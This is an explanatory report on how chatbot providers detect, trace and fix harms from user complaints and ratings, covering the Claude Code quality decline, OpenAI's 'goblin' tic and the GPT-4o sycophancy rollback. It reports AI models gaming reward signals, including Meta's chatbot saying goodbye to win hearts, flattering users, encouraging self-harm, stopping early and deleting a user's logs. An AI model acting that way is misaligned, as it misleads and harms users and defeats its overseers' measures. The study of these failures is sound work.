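Counting by category works only if someone has created the right category, and a new kind of harm may not have one. Language models can help by reading the free text of complaints and sorting it into groups. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) describes prompts for two of the steps, which it used on chats with a cloud company's support service. A chatbot provider could proceed as follows:

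1. A language model reads each complaint and writes a short description of every separate problem in it.
2. It assigns each description to an existing group, or to "Others" if none fits.
3. At regular intervals, it looks for new groups among the "Others".
4. The provider counts the reports in each group and applies a control chart or the PRR.
5. A person reads a sample from any group that triggers an alarm.

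The third step is the hardest. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) tested ways of grouping descriptions of errors in AI-written text against a person's grouping. Asking a model to sort all the descriptions at once worked well for small sets and strong models but failed with a weaker model. Having the model take one description at a time, and either add it to a group or start a new one, was more reliable. Conventional clustering software did poorly. Newer models may well handle large sets better, but the models tested sometimes merged groups that the person had kept apart or split one of the person's groups.

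Such differences can decide whether an alarm goes off. If the model splits six reports of the same harm into three groups of two, no group reaches the three reports that the PRR criteria require. Sorting mistakes can also hide a rare harm. If there are five real reports of self-harm and the model wrongly adds 1% of 1,000 ordinary complaints to their group, the group will contain ten false reports and only five real ones.

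A provider that switches to a new model for sorting complaints may also see a group double in size overnight. To check whether the complaints themselves have changed, it can have both models sort the same set of earlier complaints and compare the counts.

### How many people were exposed

A rise in reports can mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that people are reporting a larger share of the harm. To tell the first two explanations apart, we need to measure exposure, the number of times the harm could have happened.

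Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure for the chatbot self-harm cases they found in incident databases. They estimated that US users sought support about suicide or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

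The fall in the share is less certain than the rise in use. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the fall from OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly in difficult test conversations, and applied those figures to every chatbot. In simulations that allowed for errors in their estimates, use grew while the harm per conversation fell in 59% of runs, and the harm per conversation rose in 10%. The trend was too weak to classify in the remaining 32%.

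A provider can measure the rate of reports much better for its own service, because it knows how many conversations took place. It still has to choose which conversations to divide by. If only 1 in 1,000 conversations concerns self-harm, the number of self-harm reports per million conversations of all kinds will fall whenever more people use the chatbot for programming, even if its answers about self-harm are no safer.

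### Correcting for late reports

Recent periods always look safer than they were, because some people haven't reported yet. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new infections and use nowcasting, which estimates the current total from the reports that have arrived so far. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied this and other public-health methods to the AI Incident Database. Their model has four inputs:

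- incidents from the database, which held 1,200 when they collected the data in October 2025
- a measure of exposure, such as miles driven by autonomous vehicles
- a model of the delay between an incident and its report
- Google search trends, as a measure of public attention.

For autonomous vehicles, the average delay was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve, which suits data with many short delays and a few very long ones. Their fitted values imply that half of all reports arrive within about 17 days. The correction is

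estimated total = reports so far / share of reports expected by now

| Time since the incidents | Share reported, from the fitted curve | Estimated total if 10 reports have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 37% | 27 |
| 30 days | 59% | 17 |
| 180 days | 82% | 12 |

The correction covers only the latest six months, although the curve implies that nearly a fifth of reports take longer. The newest estimates are also the least certain, because one extra report after a week adds almost three incidents to the estimated total. The method fails if reporting delays suddenly change, as they might after a news story.

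To make this correction, a chatbot provider needs to record when each conversation took place as well as when the complaint arrived. Otherwise it may blame a version released on Friday for conversations that happened the previous Monday.

### How the public-health model performed

Abraham and colleagues wanted to place each kind of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". They tested this model on autonomous vehicles because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days, which provides an independent record.

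The database had 75 incidents, based on 565 media reports from 2014 to 2025. Its monthly counts barely followed the official collision counts, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting the database by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The two sources put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement.

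Mileage data revealed a possible trend that the incident count did not show. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while autonomous vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat while the rate per mile fell, although the fall could be due to chance. Some of the incidents happened outside California, so 1.67 overstates the rate in the state.

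Abraham and colleagues also applied the model to 296 deepfake incidents, using the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub as a rough measure of exposure. They found a lasting increase starting in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. The result held when they changed the model's settings, but there was no official record to check it against.

They conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the model as one source of evidence. In their demonstration, they read the vehicle reports and picked out three turning points, including the arrival and departure of the robotaxi company Cruise in California. This is a weak test of expert judgement, because they already knew what had happened.

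The failure is due more to the limits of news-based databases than to the methods, because no formula can recover incidents that never made the news. A provider has many more reports and knows its exposure exactly, so the same corrections should work better on its own data.

### Publicity, new users and launches

News coverage can make a problem appear to grow while it is shrinking. Cruise stopped its driverless operations in October 2023, and its officially recorded collisions fell to almost zero. But autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage.

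In the earlier example, five of 100 victims reported the harm. If a news story tells people where to complain and the share rises from 5% to 15%, the provider will get 15 reports even though the number of victims hasn't changed. To check whether the harm has become more common, the provider can look for it in random samples of conversations from before and after the story. If it is equally common in both, only the reporting has changed.

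New users can raise the complaint rate without anyone's experience getting worse. Suppose established users give a negative rating to 0.1% of answers and new users to 0.3%. If new users' share of the traffic grows from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 0.12% to 0.16%, an increase of a third. Charting the two groups separately would show that neither group's rate had changed.

A model launch brings new users, publicity, and complaints from people who preferred the old model. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that the number of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with the GPT-3.5 period. They attribute the increase to the model's popularity but don't give usage figures, so readers can't tell whether incidents per user also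 increased.

Providers can also mistake reports of a real fault for ordinary complaints. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, complaints about its coding tool in March 2026 were at first "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback".

### Staged rollouts

A staged rollout begins with an A/B test. The provider gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users, often called a canary, and compares them with a control group on the old version. The provider gradually expands the rollout if the new version does well, and restores the old version if it doesn't. News stories, weekends and new users affect both groups alike, so they can't explain a difference between the groups. A difference could still come from users reacting to novelty, because only one group sees the new version.

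*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic and watching errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. This may provide too few ratings to detect a problem. On a service with a million responses a day, 5% of traffic gives 100,000 responses in two days and, at the usual rate of 0.1%, about 100 negative ratings. Compared with a control group of the same size, the provider could reliably detect only an increase of about 44% or more. If each response is a separate conversation, the harm that affects 1 in 10,000 conversations would be expected to have ten victims and produce an average of 0.5 reports, leaving a 61% chance that nobody reports it.

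*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems with automated checks on new software. Some checks gave random alarms because the first groups to receive the software were too small, and engineers stopped investigating checks that were often wrong. Meta began measuring each check's precision and recall, and let engineers test a revised check on 30 days of past data before using it. In a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. A provider could test its complaint alarms the same way, by replaying feedback from past incidents and ordinary weeks.

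Checking the results too often also causes false alarms. An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the analyst runs it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. An analyst who runs it ten times as data come in, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes developers at Netflix testing repeatedly in this way to catch faults early.

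Sequential tests solve the problem by keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often someone looks. Complaints suit a test of this kind, because they arrive one at a time. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, developed one that compares the number of events in each group. A simpler version, for two groups with equal traffic, works like this:

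1. If the versions are equally good, the next complaint is equally likely to come from either group. If the new version causes twice as many complaints, the chance that it comes from the new group is two thirds.
2. The provider starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 4/3 after each complaint from the new group and by 2/3 after each one from the old group.
3. It stops the rollout if the score reaches 20. If the versions are equally good, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20.

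The score is only 2.3 after ten complaints from the new group and five from the old. If the new group's count rises to 18 while the old group's stays at five, the score reaches 23 and the rollout stops.

In one Netflix test, a sequential method took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. In another, it took 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. The previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Detection was this fast because every attempt to play a video produces data. Complaints about a chatbot are much rarer, so the same kind of test will take longer.

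### What monitors and users each find

Automated monitors are good at detecting failures that software can measure. One Microsoft monitor described by Chen and colleagues raises an alarm if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. Its alert includes the service's name and a link to a repair guide. Engineers fixed faults faster when monitors found them than when people reported them. 90.7% of the monitors' alerts went to the right team the first time.

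In this study, people reported 38.3% of the incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. People often found bad model output, because a service can return a nonsensical answer without recording an error. Of their reports, 6.6% were false alarms, compared with 11.0% for monitors.

These figures cover June 2020 to February 2024, when nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since. The people who reported incidents included Microsoft's engineers and customers. People may find the faults that are harder to fix, so the difference in repair times doesn't prove that user reports slow engineers down.

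A person's overall impression can also reveal a decline that a checklist misses. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that got worse during testing. The average reviewer score fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while scores on a nine-part technical checklist barely moved. The faulty version never reached the public. Almost all the scores came from one reviewer, so a change in that person's standards could explain part of the fall.

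AI companies also use software to judge the content of conversations. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that check messages as they appear, slower classifiers that examine suspicious conversations more closely, and periodic searches of stored logs. These methods can find harms that users do not notice, such as a false belief that the chatbot has encouraged, but they also produce many alerts that people have to check.

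| Problem | Automated monitoring | User reports |
|---|---|---|
| The service crashes or slows down | Finds it quickly and can often name the faulty part | Arrive later and are often vague |
| A fluent answer is wrong | Can mistake it for a success | Reveal it if the user notices |
| A user gladly accepts a false belief | Can find it in the transcript | Rarely reveal it |
| Someone outside the conversation suffers harm | May miss it | Reveal it if that person or a relative complains |

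A provider can use the overlap between user reports and monitoring to estimate how many incidents both miss. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one sample and then counting the marked animals in a second. Suppose monitors find 60 incidents in a month, users report 40, and 20 appear on both lists. Monitors found half of the incidents that users reported. If they also found half of all incidents, there were 120 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so both sources missed about 40.

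The estimate assumes that users are equally likely to report an incident whether or not a monitor found it. But users and monitors are both likely to catch obvious faults and miss subtle ones, so the true number of missed incidents is probably higher than 40.

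## How complaints are traced to a cause and fixed

An alarm can show that complaints have risen, but not why. Users describe symptoms, such as a coding tool that has become forgetful, and the cause may be in the model, its instructions, the software around it or the hardware. In spring 2026, Anthropic took weeks to work out that three separate changes had caused an apparent decline in the quality of Claude Code, its AI coding tool.

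### From symptom to cause

An investigation usually involves five steps, although engineers may have to go back and repeat some of them:

1. **Reproduction:** Engineers try to make the fault happen again, using the same version, settings and conversation as the user.
2. **Diagnosis:** They change one thing at a time until the fault disappears, or look for what the affected conversations have in common.
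3. **Repair:** They remove the cause, or limit the damage while they look for it.
4. **Verification:** They repeat the failing case on the version the public uses, and check that the repair hasn't broken anything else.
5. **Reply:** They tell the people who complained what went wrong and what has changed.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company diagnosed a fault from where it occurred. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's verbal habits and found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The habit grew in later models. Engineers then noticed that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

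This led the engineers to a reward they had used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit of mentioning them had then spread to answers without the personality.

### Three changes behind the Claude Code complaints

Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints to these changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What users noticed |
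|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
| Prompt limiting the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, Claude was much faster at medium effort and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the new default.

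The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a conversation after a break of more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every turn for the rest of the session. As a result, Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner.

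The third change added length limits to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model. Claude was to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more.

Two people who complained on 1 April could therefore have been affected by different faults. Someone who had set the effort to high and never took a long break would have been affected by neither. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes affected anyone with up-to-date software, but people could still have been complaining about earlier sessions. This made the reports look like signs of a vague, inconsistent decline.

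Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the faults in its tests or its staff's daily work. Some employees were using a version for testing new features instead of the public one. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

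The length limit had passed several weeks of testing too. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude models they compared, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

Small drops like this are easy to miss. Suppose a change lowers a tool's completion rate on test tasks from 70% to 67%. By the formula for comparing complaint rates, engineers would need about 3,760 attempts with each version to detect the difference reliably, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. In Anthropic's case, chance is a less likely explanation because two models showed a similar drop.

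Anthropic says its users made the fixes possible, particularly those who used the `/feedback` command or posted specific, reproducible examples. Engineers can design a test from a report that Claude forgot its plan after the user's lunch break, but not from a complaint that Claude has become lazy.

### What the users' logs showed

Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's own computer. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) argues that this made an outside investigation possible, since users of products that store sessions in the cloud couldn't have done the same. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

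*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) reports that Claude went from reading 6.6 files per edit to 2.0. A script designed to catch Claude stopping early or asking for unnecessary permission had never triggered before 8 March, but it triggered 173 times in the next 17 days. Around the time Laurenzo published her findings, an outside benchmark tracker still rated Claude Code's performance as normal.

The measurements in Laurenzo's report proved more reliable than the explanations offered for them. Laurenzo accused Anthropic of secretly cutting Claude's reasoning and hiding the evidence. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team and posts as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning had changed only the display. He recommended a higher effort setting, but Laurenzo's team was already using the maximum.

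Cherny then examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions were set to high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, so he suspected a feature that lets the model decide how long to think. Anthropic's final account doesn't list that feature among the causes.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judges that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes, but the dates match less closely. The decline in her data began in mid-February, before the first change, and the script's 173 alerts preceded the deletion bug. If her team was using maximum effort at the time, none of the three changes explains those alerts.

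There may have been another fault, or the team's work may have changed. The logs all came from one compiler project. Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), a version of the analysis from the engineer who worked on the data, adds that Claude wrote it and that Claude had deleted his January logs, leaving only summary figures for the month he considered normal.

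### Complaints with no single cause

OpenAI had a similar problem with its coding tool, Codex, in autumn 2025. Public complaints were increasing, but neither staff use nor the main product metrics immediately showed a fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. The team also moved all employees to the public setup and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Soon the team was sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

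The engineers found several small problems but no large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex became less accurate each time it summarised a long conversation to make room for more. A bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions could make Codex switch languages mid-answer. Users also complained that tasks were taking longer, although average response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

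The team also found that its software was adding two extra line breaks to each request, but concluded that they made no difference. Anything that changed shortly before the complaints can look like the cause, so engineers need to test whether undoing the change removes the fault.

### From quality faults to safety faults

The Claude Code and Codex complaints were about quality, but several lessons also apply to safety. One apparent problem can have several causes, staff need to test the version the public uses, and one detailed report is more useful than many vague ones.

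Safety faults are harder to investigate because users may not notice them, and those who do can't always help to reproduce them. A programmer can run a failed task again, but a company shouldn't ask a user to repeat a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged them to self-harm. Its engineers can replay the transcript in a test account instead, but they may also need the user's settings and anything the chatbot remembered from earlier conversations.

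If a fault is dangerous, such as a chatbot giving out instructions for suicide, the company should restrict the chatbot first and look for the cause afterwards. It was reasonable for Anthropic to spend more than a week confirming why Claude was forgetful, because forgetfulness was not dangerous.

It is hard to confirm that a repair worked when the harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 prompts of a certain kind. If a repair did nothing, engineers who ran 1,000 tests would still have a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. They would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 1 in 10,000. If they used prompts that triggered the fault once in 50 attempts before the repair, they would need only about 150 tests, but the result would apply only to prompts like those.

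### Five kinds of repair

The times in this table are rough estimates, and a complicated fault can take much longer.

| Repair | Time to take effect | What it reaches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Hours to days | Products that use the prompt | Can affect unrelated behaviour |
| Rollback | Hours to days | Users of the faulty version | Brings back the problems the update solved |
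| Filter | Days | Messages or accounts it checks | Blocks some harmless use |
| Test that blocks releases | Days to write | Future versions only | Doesn't help current users |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Every product that uses the new model | Can change other behaviour |

A prompt change can suppress a fault without removing it from the model. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the source of the goblin mentions, so it added an instruction to Codex to prevent them. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the mentions back. Prompt changes can also cause new problems. Anthropic's length limit, two prompt sentences intended to make Claude less wordy, also made its code worse.

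A rollback is often the safest quick repair because the company already knows how the old version behaves. OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. But a rollback can also bring back the old version's problems. When Anthropic restored the higher effort setting, it accepted longer waits and let users choose lower effort for simple tasks. A fix may also not reach everyone at once. Anthropic fixed the deletion bug in a new version of Claude Code, so people who hadn't updated presumably still had it.

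Filters can themselves cause complaints. OpenAI said on its status page that its abuse and fraud prevention systems had wrongly restricted certain accounts, which caused some of the reports of Codex usage limits running out too quickly. A filter on a chatbot's answers can make a similar mistake, such as blocking the answer to a nurse's question about an overdose.

Tests prevent a fault from returning only if someone runs them and acts on the results. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude less intelligent.

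Retraining comes closest to removing the cause. OpenAI dropped the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. Filters like this need care, because OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

A company can combine these repairs. After a serious safety fault, it could roll back the update the same day, add the harmful conversations to its release tests, and retrain the model before releasing another update.

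### Which responses become public

Nobody outside the companies has a complete record of the repairs they choose. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied publicly reported responses. They collected one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, extracted the responses and sorted them into 32 types. It found no response in 2,803 of the articles.

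| Reported response | Share of classified entries, range across the three databases |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction of a system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, or financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training or support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

An entry can have up to five labels, so the shares overlap. The labels cover actions by courts and regulators as well as by the companies responsible. The figures can't show whether companies prefer investigations to technical repairs, because reporters cover lawsuits but usually not the retraining of a model. Denial is probably also more common than the figures suggest, since reporters rarely write about a company that stays silent.

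The labels also don't distinguish repairs a company announced from repairs it carried out. When Popchanovska and colleagues had another model check 375 of the extracted statements against the articles, 86.7% were faithful. Most of the others had lost a qualification or an attribution, which can make a promised repair read as a completed one.

In one case studied by Popchanovska and colleagues, the news site CNET told its staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. In another, after the death of a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, the company said it was working on stronger protections for teenagers and on ways to connect users with people they trust. The researchers classify these changes as "announced only". OpenAI has since introduced Trusted Contact, but the launch doesn't show that the feature prevents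 harm.

Claude Code users had similar doubts about Anthropic's repairs. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found that the system prompt contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed the word limits. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which isn't in the instruction Anthropic published, so the user may have found a different line. Reading the current prompt would show whether the word limits are gone, but only repeating the test that showed the 3% drop would show whether quality has recovered.

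### Replying before the cause is known

Anthropic published its full explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change, and reset subscribers' usage limits. By then many users had lost patience. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's earlier messages had implied that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and one still doubted, after reading the explanation, that all the problems were fixed. Anthropic rejects the charge that it wasn't open with users.

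Part of the problem was that Anthropic explained the complaints before it finished diagnosing them. Cherny's advice to raise the effort setting would have helped people affected by the first change, but not those affected by the deletion bug. His team also closed Laurenzo's report as "completed" while still investigating another possible fault. Anthropic could more accurately have replied early on that its engineers hadn't yet reproduced the problem, and asked for the details they needed.

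### Reading a conversation with the user's consent

Engineers often need to read a conversation to find out what went wrong, and a company that never reads conversations may be unable to investigate a complaint. But conversations may contain medical details, passwords or an employer's code, so reading them freely invades users' privacy.

Asking for consent when someone complains makes the conflict easier to manage, because the user chooses which conversation to share. Claude Code offers several levels of sharing, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*:

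| What the user does | What Anthropic receives | How long it keeps the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the session survey | The rating only | No transcript |
| Agrees to a follow-up request | The transcript and session log | Up to 6 months |
| Uses `/feedback` | The full conversation, including code | 5 years |

Anthropic says it can't use the survey answers, or transcripts shared after the survey, to train its models. Before uploading a transcript, Claude Code removes passwords for other software if they match known patterns, but it sends source code and file contents unchanged.

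The terms for feedback have become broader. An earlier version of *Data usage* promised to keep feedback transcripts for only 30 days, because they could be sensitive, and not to train generative models on them. The limit is now five years, which lets engineers return to old complaints when a pattern emerges. But a leak could expose far more data, and some users may decide not to report problems.

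Users can expose private data by posting evidence in public. Anthropic warns against sharing one of Claude Code's diagnostic files because it contains the entire conversation and the user's credentials. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a respondent asked a user to reproduce the fault in a new chat and send the session's ID through a private support request.

Some customers can't share transcripts. Organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement never see the follow-up request after the survey. They can still help by reproducing the fault with invented data, so engineers can study it without seeing anything confidential.

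Consent is less useful when the user is the source of the danger. A stalker is unlikely to share the conversations in which he planned his next message, and his victim can't consent for him. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may analyse conversations from consumer accounts that have been flagged for safety review, even if the user hasn't agreed to training. This gives investigators evidence they couldn't get by asking, but a mistaken flag can expose an innocent person's private chats.

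## What happens when models are trained on user ratings

Training on ratings can make a model more popular without making it more useful. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each trained models on the reactions of real users and described what went wrong. Earlier experiments with simulated users had pointed to worse problems.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, and they do so on about 0.1% of its messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to get more hearts.

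They chose hearts because hearts predicted better than thumbs up whether new users would still be active in their second week. When the share of first-day answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds. This is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

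The training worked like this:

1. Meta collected a million answers, along with up to ten turns of the conversation before each one. It included 100,000 answers with hearts, far more than their natural share, so that there were enough to learn from.
2. It trained a small reward model to predict the chance that an answer would get a heart.
3. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote four answers to each of many prompts. Training then made the highest-scoring answers more likely.
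4. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, did the same with their own sets of prompts. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

In step 2, the reward model's penalty is −ln(*p*) if the answer got a heart and −ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't, where *p* is the predicted chance of a heart. A prediction of 10% gives a penalty of 2.30 with a heart and 0.11 without one. Every answer without a heart counts as a negative example, so a correct answer that the user read and used but didn't react to looks the same as a bad one.

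Given one answer with a heart and one without, the reward model ranked the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried removing unsafe examples from the data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward model to compensate.

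They then compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the hearts received. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts in a live test, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
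| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered about a million prompts, so the baseline received roughly 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version 1,280. The aggressive version's gain is clearly real, but the moderate version's is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%.

Han and colleagues give the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula is a better guide. Under it, a gap of 0.25 points means that a typical baseline answer would be judged more helpful than a typical aggressive one about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss per answer, but it would affect a very large number of people.

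### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned this association, and the trained chatbot then said goodbye when nobody was leaving. It answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

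The design may have made this easier. Each reward model scored only answers to its own prompts, so apparently nothing rewarded the chatbot for being helpful on the prompts used for hearts.

The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, so not all of the change was a trick. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where many users may have wanted a warmer reply. Still, the reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions, more than the number of hearts did. We would expect this gap if part of the score came from exploiting the reward model's errors, although chance could also explain it.

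Another Meta team had similar trouble with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. They found four biases:

- **Timing:** Users often skip the thumbs up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so training favours long answers over questions.
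- **Endings:** Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and farewells are common.
- **Subject:** Some kinds of conversation get far more positive ratings than others. A reward model can score well by recognising romantic role-play, for example, without judging the answer.
- **Earlier turns:** The score can reflect how happy the user already was instead of the quality of the latest reply.

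The team also saw a reward model's score diverge from users' real behaviour. Seven of the eight versions it launched between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement. The exception was version 12, which reduced activity per active user by 2.9%. On user traffic, the reward model had preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with usually 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from inside the company, it preferred version 12's answers only 43.7% of the time, which suggests that training had overfitted to one set of data.

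The main reward in this system came from trained annotators who compared answers, and predictions of user behaviour were secondary, so Version 12 isn't only a lesson about user ratings. A company that replaced thumbs ratings with paid judges would still have to watch for the same problem.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI combined several changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

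In an invented example of how this can happen, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.9 on predicted ratings. Each answer's total is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

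The flattering answer scores higher once the weight on thumbs-up/down ratings exceeds 0.3. If three separate changes each effectively added 0.12 to that weight, testing any one of them alone would reveal no problem, but a model trained with all three would learn to flatter.

The results of OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on real users. In these A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it the next day.

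The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Either way, OpenAI knew of the doubts and launched HH because users had liked it.

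| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, known internally as GG |
| 24–25 April | It rolls out HH to all users |
| 27 April | It decides to withdraw HH, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| 28 April | It starts restoring GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | It publishes its detailed explanation |
| August | It makes GPT-5 the default model |

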